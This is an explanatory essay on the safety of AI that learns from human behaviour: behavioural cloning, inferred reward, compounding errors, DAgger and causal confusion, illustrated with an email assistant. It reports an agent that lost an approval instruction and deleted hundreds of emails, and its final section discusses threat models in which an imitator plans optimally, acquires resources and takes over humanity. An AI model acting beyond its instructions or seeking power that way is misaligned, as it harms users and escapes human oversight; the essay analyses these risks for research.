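# The safety of AI that learns from human behaviour with an imperfect model of human values

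## Copying people, inferring their values, and where each can go wrong

An AI system can learn what to do from people either by copying their actions or by inferring from those actions what people value and then choosing whatever serves those values best. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier to show than to specify. One of the earliest successes was ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a small neural network learned from demonstrations to steer a vehicle using camera images. It later drove across North America, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field.

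*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes, 1993) describes a program that learned to help a computer user by watching and imitating the user's actions, and from feedback when it acted wrongly. Two years later, MIT News reported on Maxims, an email program from the same laboratory that could rank messages by sender. Assistants that run on language models now do much more of the work of managing email, and *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) warns against letting one send mail without its owner's approval.

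A sales representative at a software company wants an AI assistant to handle her mail. She is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the system learns from. The assistant has to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A situation here is a message together with everything that came before it, and the actions include archiving, forwarding, drafting a reply and sending one. The rule uses probabilities because she does not always treat the same kind of message the same way.

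### Three designs

The simplest design copies her. Engineers record pairs of situation and action and train a model to predict the action from the situation, as they would train it to predict any other label. This is behavioural cloning. Its product is an imitator, a learned policy meant to choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, give the standard loss, which is the average over the recorded pairs of

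$$-\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the imitator gives to the action $a$ that the person really took in situation $s$. Suppose she archived a newsletter. An imitator that gave archiving a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6. Whether archiving was a good idea does not enter into it. That is part of the appeal: Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a paper of 2025, describe the target of such training as "indistinguishability from humans", and they consider that a safe thing to aim at.

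A second design infers her values from the same records. The system estimates a scoring function, the learned values, as a stand-in for what she wants, then picks the actions with the highest expected total score. Researchers call the estimation step inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a score, the reward, and uses trial and error to find a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Developers can also fit the scoring function to people's judgements of a system's outputs, in which case they call it a reward model.

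To infer people's values from their actions, a learner needs a human model, which is an assumption about how people's values affect what they do. The usual assumption, as Osa and colleagues describe it, is that the demonstrations are at least approximately optimal for the reward the learner is trying to recover.

The extra step of inferring a score helps in new situations. The survey describes a four-legged robot whose builders used demonstrations to learn how bad it was to step on different features of the terrain, so the robot could plan its footsteps on other terrains too. An assistant that had correctly worked out how much the representative cares about long-standing clients could likewise handle a complaint of a kind she had never received. But the resulting policy depends on how accurate the inferred score is, just as a cloned policy depends on how accurately it maps situations to actions.

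The third design starts from the imitator and tries to improve on it. The system looks for a policy with a high learned score but pays a penalty for departing from the imitator's probabilities:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{score}] - \lambda \times \text{divergence from the imitator}.$$

When the constant $\lambda$ is large, the assistant writes very nearly what the representative would write, and as $\lambda$ gets smaller, it moves further towards responses that score higher.

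Designers want more than copying because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes. Imitators that do beat people typically do so by being faster and more consistent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the same objection to pure imitation and suggests that a model that predicts people, instead of imitating the ones on record, might get further, because it could predict what abler people than any it has seen would do.

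### Where language models fit

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give high probability to each next token in an enormous body of mostly human text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls this the fundamental training objective of modern language models. This objective is a case of behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the prompt plus the tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action, with the same loss as above. The demonstrators are everyone who wrote the text, and which of them the model imitates depends on the prompt.

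Developers usually follow this with a second round of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning, on examples they have selected. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also counts this stage as mainly imitation learning. Developers then use reinforcement learning, often with a score shaped by people's ratings. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) says that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive base policy, which is the third design. Outsiders can't verify that this is true of all of them, because the leading developers publish little about their training methods, but it is standard to use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

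### Three sources of error

The imitator can wrongly predict what the representative would do. Demonstrations for every situation usually cost too much to collect, as Osa and colleagues point out, so the learner often faces situations that the records don't cover. An assistant that has never seen her answer a lawyer's letter, for example, has to guess how she would reply. Its replies also affect what clients send next, so small copying errors can compound over a sequence of actions.

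The values an AI learns can differ from the real ones. Suppose an assistant infers from months of someone's quick replies to clients that she values speed. She actually wants clients to feel looked after, and speed usually helps. An assistant that maximises speed will answer a bereaved client's note in four seconds, which may seem uncaring. This is called overoptimisation, which means pushing a learned score so high that the true value it stands for falls. Cohen, Bengio and their co-authors warn that a reward that only rarely departs from the designers' true aims can still lead to very bad results.

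Finally, the person can act against her own values. She puts off difficult messages, snaps at a colleague late on a Friday and agrees to meetings she regrets. An accurate imitator repeats these lapses about as often as she commits them, so it causes about as much harm as she already lives with. A system that infers her values from the lapses can do more harm. If its human model assumes that she usually chooses what she prefers, it treats her delays as evidence that difficult clients do not matter to her. If it then maximises a score based on that inference, it may neglect those clients far more than she ever did.

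A similar error occurs when the representative and the assistant have different information. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who walks around an obstacle that a robot cannot detect. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when nothing is in the way. The representative may leave an email unanswered because she settled the matter by phone, and it will look to an assistant that sees only the inbox as if she chooses not to answer such emails.

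A system that copies a person reproduces her lapses and adds its own prediction errors, but it has no score to get wrong. A system that infers her values depends on the score it learns, and her lapses distort that score. A system that combines the two has both an imperfect imitator and an imperfect score. It is not obvious in advance whether the imitator will limit the effect of errors in the score or whether optimisation will lead to cases where both are wrong.

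### Several hypotheses about one person

A Bayesian learner can consider many hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy instead of committing to one. It starts by giving each hypothesis a prior weight. After each action it observes, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are called the posterior. Suppose the demonstrator answers clients the same day with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another, and the two start with equal weight. After three same-day answers, the first hypothesis has 85 per cent of the weight.

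A simplicity prior assigns higher initial probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) treat hypotheses as computer programs and suggest a prior weight proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. They concede that program length depends on the programming language and that there is no clear way to choose one. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) uses a more modest version, which gives more weight to policies with fewer and simpler programs for detecting features of a situation.

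A learner can find the true demonstrator by updating only if that demonstrator is among the hypotheses it considers. This assumption is called realisability, and misspecification is the case in which none of the hypotheses is true. The 2021 paper's guarantees need realisability. The paper makes the assumption as mild as possible by including, in theory, every policy that a program could compute, but a learner running on real hardware considers far fewer.

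A learner can become almost certain of something false if the true agent isn't among the possibilities it considers. In the paper's toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurant features for her clients, partly at random. The learner assumes that she requests each feature with a probability of one-third, two-thirds or 1, and the true agent always fits one of these patterns. Suppose instead that she asked for a vegetarian restaurant with a probability of one-half. The first "no" rules out a probability of 1. After that, every "yes" doubles the odds of two-thirds against one-third, and every "no" halves them. If the learner starts with equal weights and sees 55 "yes" and 45 "no" requests, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, it gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of two-thirds. With more data, the odds swing even more widely, and the learner is almost certain of a wrong probability most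 of the time.

Models of people can fail in the same way. If every hypothesis assumes that the representative chooses what she prefers, the learner can't conclude that she procrastinates, however much email it sees.

### Measuring how far apart two policies are

The third design needs a measure of how far the system has moved from the imitator, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions it is

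$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ match, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. When the actions come from $p$, it is the average evidence per action for $p$ over $q$.

The order of the two matters. Let the assistant have just two actions, holding a draft for approval and sending it. The imitator holds with probability 0.99 and sends with probability 0.01. A system tuned for a higher score does each half the time. Then

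$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{system} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61,$$

while the same sum with the roles exchanged comes to about 0.64. The first figure is larger because it averages over what the system does, and the system often does something that the imitator hardly ever would. For that reason designers who want to restrain a system put the system first.

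Behavioural cloning minimises the divergence in the opposite order, from demonstrator to imitator. Suppose the representative never sends a message without her manager's approval, and the imitator does so 1 per cent of the time. The divergence from demonstrator to imitator is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, which is an excellent fit. The divergence from imitator to demonstrator is infinite, because the imitator sometimes sends a message without approval and she never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use a similar two-outcome case to prove that a system can stay very close to an imitator that fits a trusted person very well, while the divergence from the system to the person is infinite.

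### Which errors stay in proportion

An error is proportionate if halving it roughly halves the harm. If an assistant misfiles one newsletter in a hundred instead of one in two hundred, it wastes about twice as much of the representative's time. Other errors do not scale this way. One wrong message in ten thousand can reveal a client's confidential prices to a rival, and a score that is right about almost every action can still be highest for an action the representative would hate.

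The extreme case is a catastrophe, an outcome so bad that no later good performance makes up for it. Whether an error can cause one depends partly on the environment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after each crash with one that has only one car. They say that earlier formal work on imitation all assumed the first kind of environment, where the agent can start over. Their example of the second kind is handling a sales representative's email, because nobody can restart a relationship with a real client or simulate in advance everything that clients will ask for.

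Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes a milder accident. Summer Yue had told OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed its working record and lost the instruction, and the agent trashed or archived hundreds of messages. The lost instruction caused the accident, not bad imitation. An owner can often recover trashed mail, but nobody can reliably take back a message that a client has read.

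Anyone assessing a system that learns from people therefore needs to know which of its errors cause harm in proportion to their size, which do not, and what each proposed safeguard assumes. A quantiliser, which picks at random among the better-scoring human-like actions, relies on disasters being rare among the actions it draws from. An assistant that asks the representative whenever it is unsure, and leaves the choice to her, relies on her being available and on its own ability to recognise when it is unsure. Having her approve every message before it goes out still relies on her spotting the bad ones.

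## How small copying errors grow over a sequence of actions

Suppose engineers test the email assistant on a thousand of the representative's recorded decisions and it gets all but one right. That error rate of 0.001 applies to situations that arose from her usual actions. Once the assistant starts acting, its own actions shape the situations it faces. For example, it might send a client last year's price list, and the client might reply with two conflicting figures and copy in his manager. The representative never sent the wrong list, so the records contain no thread like this one, and the assistant is now more likely to make another mistake.

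This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift or distributional shift. Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that imitation violates this assumption, because the learned policy influences the inputs it later receives. They also worked out how bad the consequences can be.

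### The quadratic bound

Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (a lost step). Let $\epsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choice in situations that the demonstrator's own behaviour produces. Write $J$ for the expected total cost of a policy, $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ for the imitator. The result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

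$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The argument is short if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the imitator meets only situations that the demonstrator would have met, so its chance of erring at step $i$ is at most the rate $\epsilon_i$ for that step. The chance of at least one mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, which cannot exceed $T\epsilon$. Now assume the worst, that after one mistake every step costs 1 more than it would have cost the demonstrator. The extra cost at step $t$ is then at most the chance of a mistake by that step, and adding up the steps gives

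$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t) \le T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon.$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound. Either way, doubling the length of a task can roughly quadruple the loss.

Take $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, and suppose that recovery is impossible. Step $t$ is lost unless the imitator has chosen correctly all $t$ times, so the expected number of lost steps is

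$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9.$$

If something corrects every error immediately, each mistake loses one step and the expected loss is only $T\epsilon = 0.1$. The imitator is equally accurate in both cases, but its expected loss is almost fifty times larger without correction. The losses behind the 4.9 average are also uneven, since about 90 per cent of runs contain no mistake and the others lose about 51 steps on average.

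| Steps in the task | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, every error corrected at once | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so nobody can improve the bound in general. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which a model trains with the correct previous output as its input but has to use its own when it runs. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. In most tasks, mistakes compound less than that. A clumsy sentence in one email does not make the next ninety-nine worse, and a client who gets the wrong price list usually accepts a correction.

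### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's own situations

More recordings of good behaviour may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller on recordings of a person playing the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. The controller kept falling off the track, and training it on more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, so they contained little about how to get back from the edge.

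One remedy for these errors is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the demonstrator's choices in situations that the imitator has reached.

1. The representative handles her mail as usual, and engineers train an imitator on the records.
2. The imitator handles the mail for a number of runs, each $T$ steps long. In early rounds the engineers can let the representative's choice take effect some of the time, with a probability that falls towards zero.
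3. For every situation that came up, she states what she would have done. Her answer becomes a training label even where the imitator did something else.
4. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever imitator does best in validation.

The training procedure settles when she has to answer; imitators that decide for themselves when to ask are a different design.

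The guarantee depends on how much a single mistake can cost. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the expected total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a run in which the imitator acts for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator for the rest. Letting the imitator act for one more step raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree there. Going from a run that is all demonstrator to one that is all imitator takes $T$ such changes, so the total increase is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the imitator itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of DAgger's imitators satisfies

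$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy over the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$.

When the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If a mistake causes losses at every later step, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the loss again grows quadratically. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ may also be higher than the original $\epsilon$, because it includes errors in bad situations that the demonstrator never got into and that the imitator may find hard to learn.

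In the experiments, DAgger's kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of training, each one lap long. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A controller cloned from it often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and its records contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's controllers ran into the same obstacles during training, so their data included the planner's labels for those situations. The best controller covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

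DAgger needs an environment in which an imperfect imitator can safely practise, because the imitator's early versions act badly and the analysis assumes they make many runs of $T$ steps. When the kart fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track, but a live inbox can't be reset this way. The representative would also have to label every situation, including many that arose only from the assistant's mistakes, and her answers might be less reliable for an unfamiliar thread than for one she had handled herself.

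### When the length of the task stops mattering

The bound $T^2\epsilon$ takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra start instead from the number of recorded runs. They show that behavioural cloning with the log loss can perform equally well on short and long tasks, even though the imitator never practises.

The idea is easiest to see with a deterministic demonstrator and a list of $M$ deterministic candidate policies that includes the true one. The log loss of a run is the sum of the losses at its steps, and a candidate that gives zero probability to any recorded action has an infinite loss. Training therefore keeps only candidates that match every recorded run from beginning to end. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs survives $n$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^n$, which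 is at most $e^{-pn}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every survivor has

$$p \le \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded runs, $p$ is below 1.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not depend on the number of steps, $T$. If the loss over the whole task is at most 1, because she either keeps the client or loses him, the expected loss is at most $p$ however many messages they exchange. If the loss at each step can be up to 1, the expected total loss is at most $Tp$, which grows linearly with $T$.

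This result holds only if the total penalty for a run stays within a fixed range as the task gets longer, and the set of candidate policies does not grow with the number of steps. The second condition means the imitator must use the same policy at every step. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the imitator's shortfall shrinks more slowly as recordings accumulate. In the paper's experiments, which included Atari games, the shortfall did not increase with task length.

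The true demonstrator must also be among the candidates, which is the realisability assumption again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when this assumption fails, errors under the log loss can grow with the length of the sequence. A learner with enough data and unlimited computing time could avoid this growth, but the paper proves a limit on how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it. No neural network matches a real person exactly, so it is more realistic to expect the assumption to fail, though it is hard to say how far a large model falls short of realisability in practice.

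### Actions on a continuous scale

An assistant choosing between archiving and replying can match the representative's choice exactly, but a robot choosing a steering angle can do so only by luck. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner estimates a smooth function from $n$ exact samples. The learner's error shrinks like $1/n$, but its probability of exactly matching the function at a new point remains zero. The quadratic bound and the horizon-free result both measure error by exact matches or something equivalent, so neither carries over to continuous actions.

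What can happen instead is exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues construct families of control problems in which an algorithm can get its error on the demonstrator's situations down to about $\epsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. For any algorithm that produces a simple policy, however, at least one problem in the family has an expected execution error of at least

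$$C \min\left\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steeply the policy may vary, and $M$ limits how sharply it may vary. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, but the second term in the braces caps the growth at a fixed level.

These systems damp out disturbances both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control. Errors can still grow because the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. In the proof, there are two possible pairs of system and demonstrator, and the learner has too little data to tell which is real. Each demonstrator keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the wrong one feeds its small errors back into the system and makes them larger. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would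 imitate the demonstrator poorly. In a simulation of such a system, controllers that applied either no input or random noise did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their errors did not build up.

In this theorem, a simple policy is one that varies smoothly with the current state, ignores the past, and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise. The theorem's construction fails if any of these restrictions is dropped or if the learner knows the system's dynamics. That may partly explain the success of action chunking, a robotics technique in which the robot commits to several actions at a time, and which reduced the growth of error in the simulation. Plain cloning is also enough if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies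 both remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method can always avoid exponential growth in error from demonstrations alone.

### Errors in language-model agents

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so they fall under the milder of these two cases, but their tasks are getting longer. If an agent gets each step right independently with probability 0.99, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error. At 0.999, that rises to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also argues that small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

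That calculation assumes a constant error rate, but the paper found that the rate rises as a task goes on. The experimenters gave the models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so only the execution could go wrong. Models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting a model reason at length before each answer reduced the effect. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text predicts more errors when the preceding text is full of them.

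Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix software bugs over as many as 80 turns. They compared numerical representations of runs by a small model and by the stronger model it had learned from, and found that the two drifted further apart as a run went on. In one run the small model failed to find a bug in 29 turns, then the stronger model took over and fixed it. Lauffer and colleagues generated many runs with such a handover at a random turn, kept those that passed the software's tests, and trained the small model on the stronger model's part. Compared with imitating complete expert runs, this gave a relative improvement of 14 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13 per cent for one with 32 billion. They acknowledge that their method lacks DAgger's guarantee, because the training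 situations still don't fully match those the small model meets when it acts alone.

A version closer to the original algorithm followed in May 2026, in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026). A small model and a stronger one took turns at random within each run, and the stronger one stepped in less often as training went on. The stronger model also labelled every turn with the action it would have chosen. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above the best rival training method. Because these are small models, the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

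Both experiments support the earlier explanation of how copying errors grow, but under favourable conditions. The demonstrator was another model, which can label thousands of unusual situations, and the agents worked on software that their developers could reset after a bad run. A person supervising live correspondence would tire of labelling that many situations and couldn't undo a message once it was sent.

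### Learning the wrong cue

An imitator can also fail by linking the right action to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking and doesn't stop for pedestrians. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked.

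The email assistant could make the same mistake if its records show a saved draft whenever the representative sends a reply. It might learn to reply only to messages that have drafts. If it then ran the inbox alone, it would find no drafts and send no replies, even though it had scored very well on recorded mail.

A test on held-out recordings cannot expose this error, because the false cue works there too. The worse imitator can even score higher on such a test. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a realistic driving simulator that compare a network given the car's recent path with one that was not. The network with the history predicted the demonstrator better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better) but drove about half as far (145 against 269 units of distance) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). In their own tests, adding the previous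 action to the learner's inputs made imitation worse in a range of simple control tasks and Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a widespread special case of this error. An assistant that has seen the representative archive newsletters in batches may learn to archive whatever comes after an archived message.

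De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can imitate using any subset of the cues, then finding out which subset is right. They either ask the demonstrator about situations where the candidate policies disagree most, or run the candidates and see which earns the highest reward. On two control tasks, asking the demonstrator in this way worked better than DAgger and took far fewer queries. On the Atari games, running the candidates worked but asking the demonstrator did not. The method also needs the cues in separable form, which raw images don't provide. DAgger can also correct an imitator's reliance on a false cue, because the demonstrator's labels stop agreeing with the cue once the imitator is in control, but this may take tens of thousands of labels.

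### Costs with a ceiling and runs that start again

All of these bounds limit average harm, and they assume a maximum harm per step. Ross and colleagues and Simchowitz and colleagues both set that maximum at 1. Changing the units does not remove the restriction. If one wrong message could do a million times the harm of an ordinary lost step, the bound becomes $10^6 \times T^2\epsilon$, and keeping it below 1 over 100 steps would need an error rate below one in ten billion. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, engineers would have to check about 30 billion recorded actions and find no errors. The average error rate also doesn't show where the errors occur, so an assistant that errs once in a thousand messages might make all its mistakes on letters from lawyers.

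The assumption that each run starts afresh matters as much. The theory describes separate runs of $T$ steps, and a disaster in one has no effect on the next. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's objection that real clients allow no such fresh start applies here even if the assistant nearly always recovers. Suppose it takes 100 actions a day with an error rate of 0.001, and someone corrects every ordinary mistake at once. It makes one mistake every ten days on average. If one mistake in a thousand is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake over ten years of 250 working days is about 22 per cent. Practising on the live inbox would add to that risk, so a guarantee without restarts requires an imitator that avoids the irreversible mistake the first time, for instance by leaving doubtful cases to the representative.

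## Whether an accurate imitator could still be dangerous

Better training makes irreversible copying mistakes rarer. Several researchers have argued that it could also create a new danger, because a system advanced enough to predict people very well might contain a process that uses the system's outputs to pursue its own goals. In the extreme case, the system would take control of humanity and everyone would die. Cohen and Hutter try to refute six such arguments in a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. A preprint had drawn criticism the year before.

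### The case for safety

Cohen and Hutter's own argument starts from the premise that none of the people an AI could imitate has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few of them would let it die out if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a terrible copy of anyone, and easy to tell from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody could tell from a person's, so a better learning algorithm should make that outcome less likely. They conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite needs a rigorous argument for every step.

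They make no such claim for systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, such as advanced reinforcement learners. They think these systems pose a real extinction risk and want regulators to restrict them without placing the same burden on imitators. Their claim also allows for plenty of ordinary harm, since a perfect copy of the sales representative would also copy the habit of snapping at colleagues on Fridays.

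The case that an accurate imitator would be safe depends on how it generalises. A system in a position to seize power would be in a situation that no record of human behaviour covers, and it would have to act like a person there too. It plausibly would, because a takeover is so far from normal human behaviour that even a mediocre model of people should assign it almost no probability. But this is a judgement about advanced learners, and Cohen and Hutter offer no theorem to support it.

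### Optimal planning as a simpler explanation

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short 2019 post, David Krueger points out that human decisions come partly from planning. A flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should therefore learn something like a person's planning process, though probably not exactly. The learned version might pursue aims that people do not share, and a planner with almost any aim has reason to acquire resources and avoid interference. In his example, a person plans over a limited period, or cares only up to a point about any one goal, and the learner might infer the planning without the limit. A sales representative, for instance, chases a promising lead for a few weeks and then gives up, whereas an assistant that had learned to pursue sales without learning when to stop would keep going by any means it could find.

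Krueger said this worry deserved more thought, but that he was very unsure how much it mattered. He accepted that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless, and that designers could restrict the learner to rule out solutions that resemble planning.

Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of this concern, which holds that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", and that the optimal way to achieve X usually involves taking control of humanity. They reply that an imitator has to explain all the recorded actions, and no person has ever acted optimally in that sense, since even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper does not first take control of humanity to make sure it gets written.

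In a Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior, the records can quickly outweigh the preference for a simpler program. If a program for optimal planning is 100 bits shorter than one for human-like planning, it starts with about $10^{30}$ times the weight. If the human-like program gives each recorded action a probability of 0.5 and the optimal one gives it 0.25, each action halves the odds in favour of optimal planning. The two programs have equal weight after 100 actions, and after 200 the human-like program is ahead by a factor of about $10^{30}$. A program that predicted the representative would seize her company's servers on her first morning would fall behind much faster.

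The records are consistent with a hybrid program that behaves like the person it imitates in every recorded kind of situation and plans optimally in some other kind. Cohen and Hutter consider such a program too long to be the learner's preferred explanation, because it has to describe both behaviours and specify when to switch. Their argument depends entirely on the prior. It is convincing for a learner that penalises length, but a neural network's preferences among explanations are only roughly known, and nobody can measure them in bits.

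A milder error would also be hard to detect, since two months of email cannot distinguish a person who plans one year ahead from one who plans ten years ahead. But an assistant that got this wrong would still plan roughly as people do and would not obviously be dangerous. A network might also learn planning in general before it learned the human limits on planning, which would be a reason for more caution with a half-trained system than with an accurate one. Krueger's argument is therefore a reason to check what an imitator has inferred about goals and limits, but it falls well short of showing that accurate imitators tend towards takeover.

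### Hypotheses with aims of their own

In his 2016 essay *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, Paul Christiano makes an argument about an idealised predictor whose simplicity prior covers every computer program. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument as follows.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of those universes.
2. The beings realise that a predictor somewhere may be running their universe as a hypothesis, and that the predictor's outputs affect a world they would like to influence.
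3. They broadcast sequences of data chosen at random from worlds worth influencing. By luck, one sequence matches what the predictor has seen, such as the record of some person's actions.
4. The predictor now gives weight to the program that contains them, because it fits the data.
5. At a well-chosen moment the beings broadcast something no human would do. The predictor repeats it, and the output leads to the construction of an AI that serves them.

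Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences. They note that Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

Christiano argued that such a roundabout story could be among the shorter explanations because even the true explanation is long. A program that predicts the representative's actions has to describe how the world works and then specify where in that world the data come from, and the second part alone takes many bits. He thought the beings' explanation might need fewer bits for that part.

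Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings face the same cost. They have to hit on the right world and the right place in it, and the improbability of that lucky guess adds as many bits as the direct description would. The comparison then comes down to two programs, with lengths of roughly

$$\ell_{\text{beings}} = \ell(\text{beings who broadcast}) + \ell(\text{which world}) + \ell(\text{where in it}),$$

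$$\ell_{\text{direct}} = \ell(\text{worlds worth influencing}) + \ell(\text{which world}) + \ell(\text{where in it}).$$

The last two terms are the same, so only the first terms matter. Cohen and Hutter think it takes far fewer bits to define the set of worlds directly than to describe beings who would choose from that set. The beings would have to be intelligent and willing to devote resources to a scheme whose success they could never verify. If the explanation involving these beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

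This is a good reply, though not a proof. "Worlds worth influencing" may take a long description to specify directly, while a short set of physical laws might produce beings who work out the idea for themselves. Nobody can calculate the length of either description. Cohen and Hutter report that in recent conversations they had trouble establishing whether Christiano accepts their point about the description length needed to specify where the data come from.

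Another dispute concerns computing power. A contributor to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* objects that the beings would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it while running inside one of its hypotheses. On this view, they could do so only if using the predictor took more computing power than understanding it. The answer given there is that such differences are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

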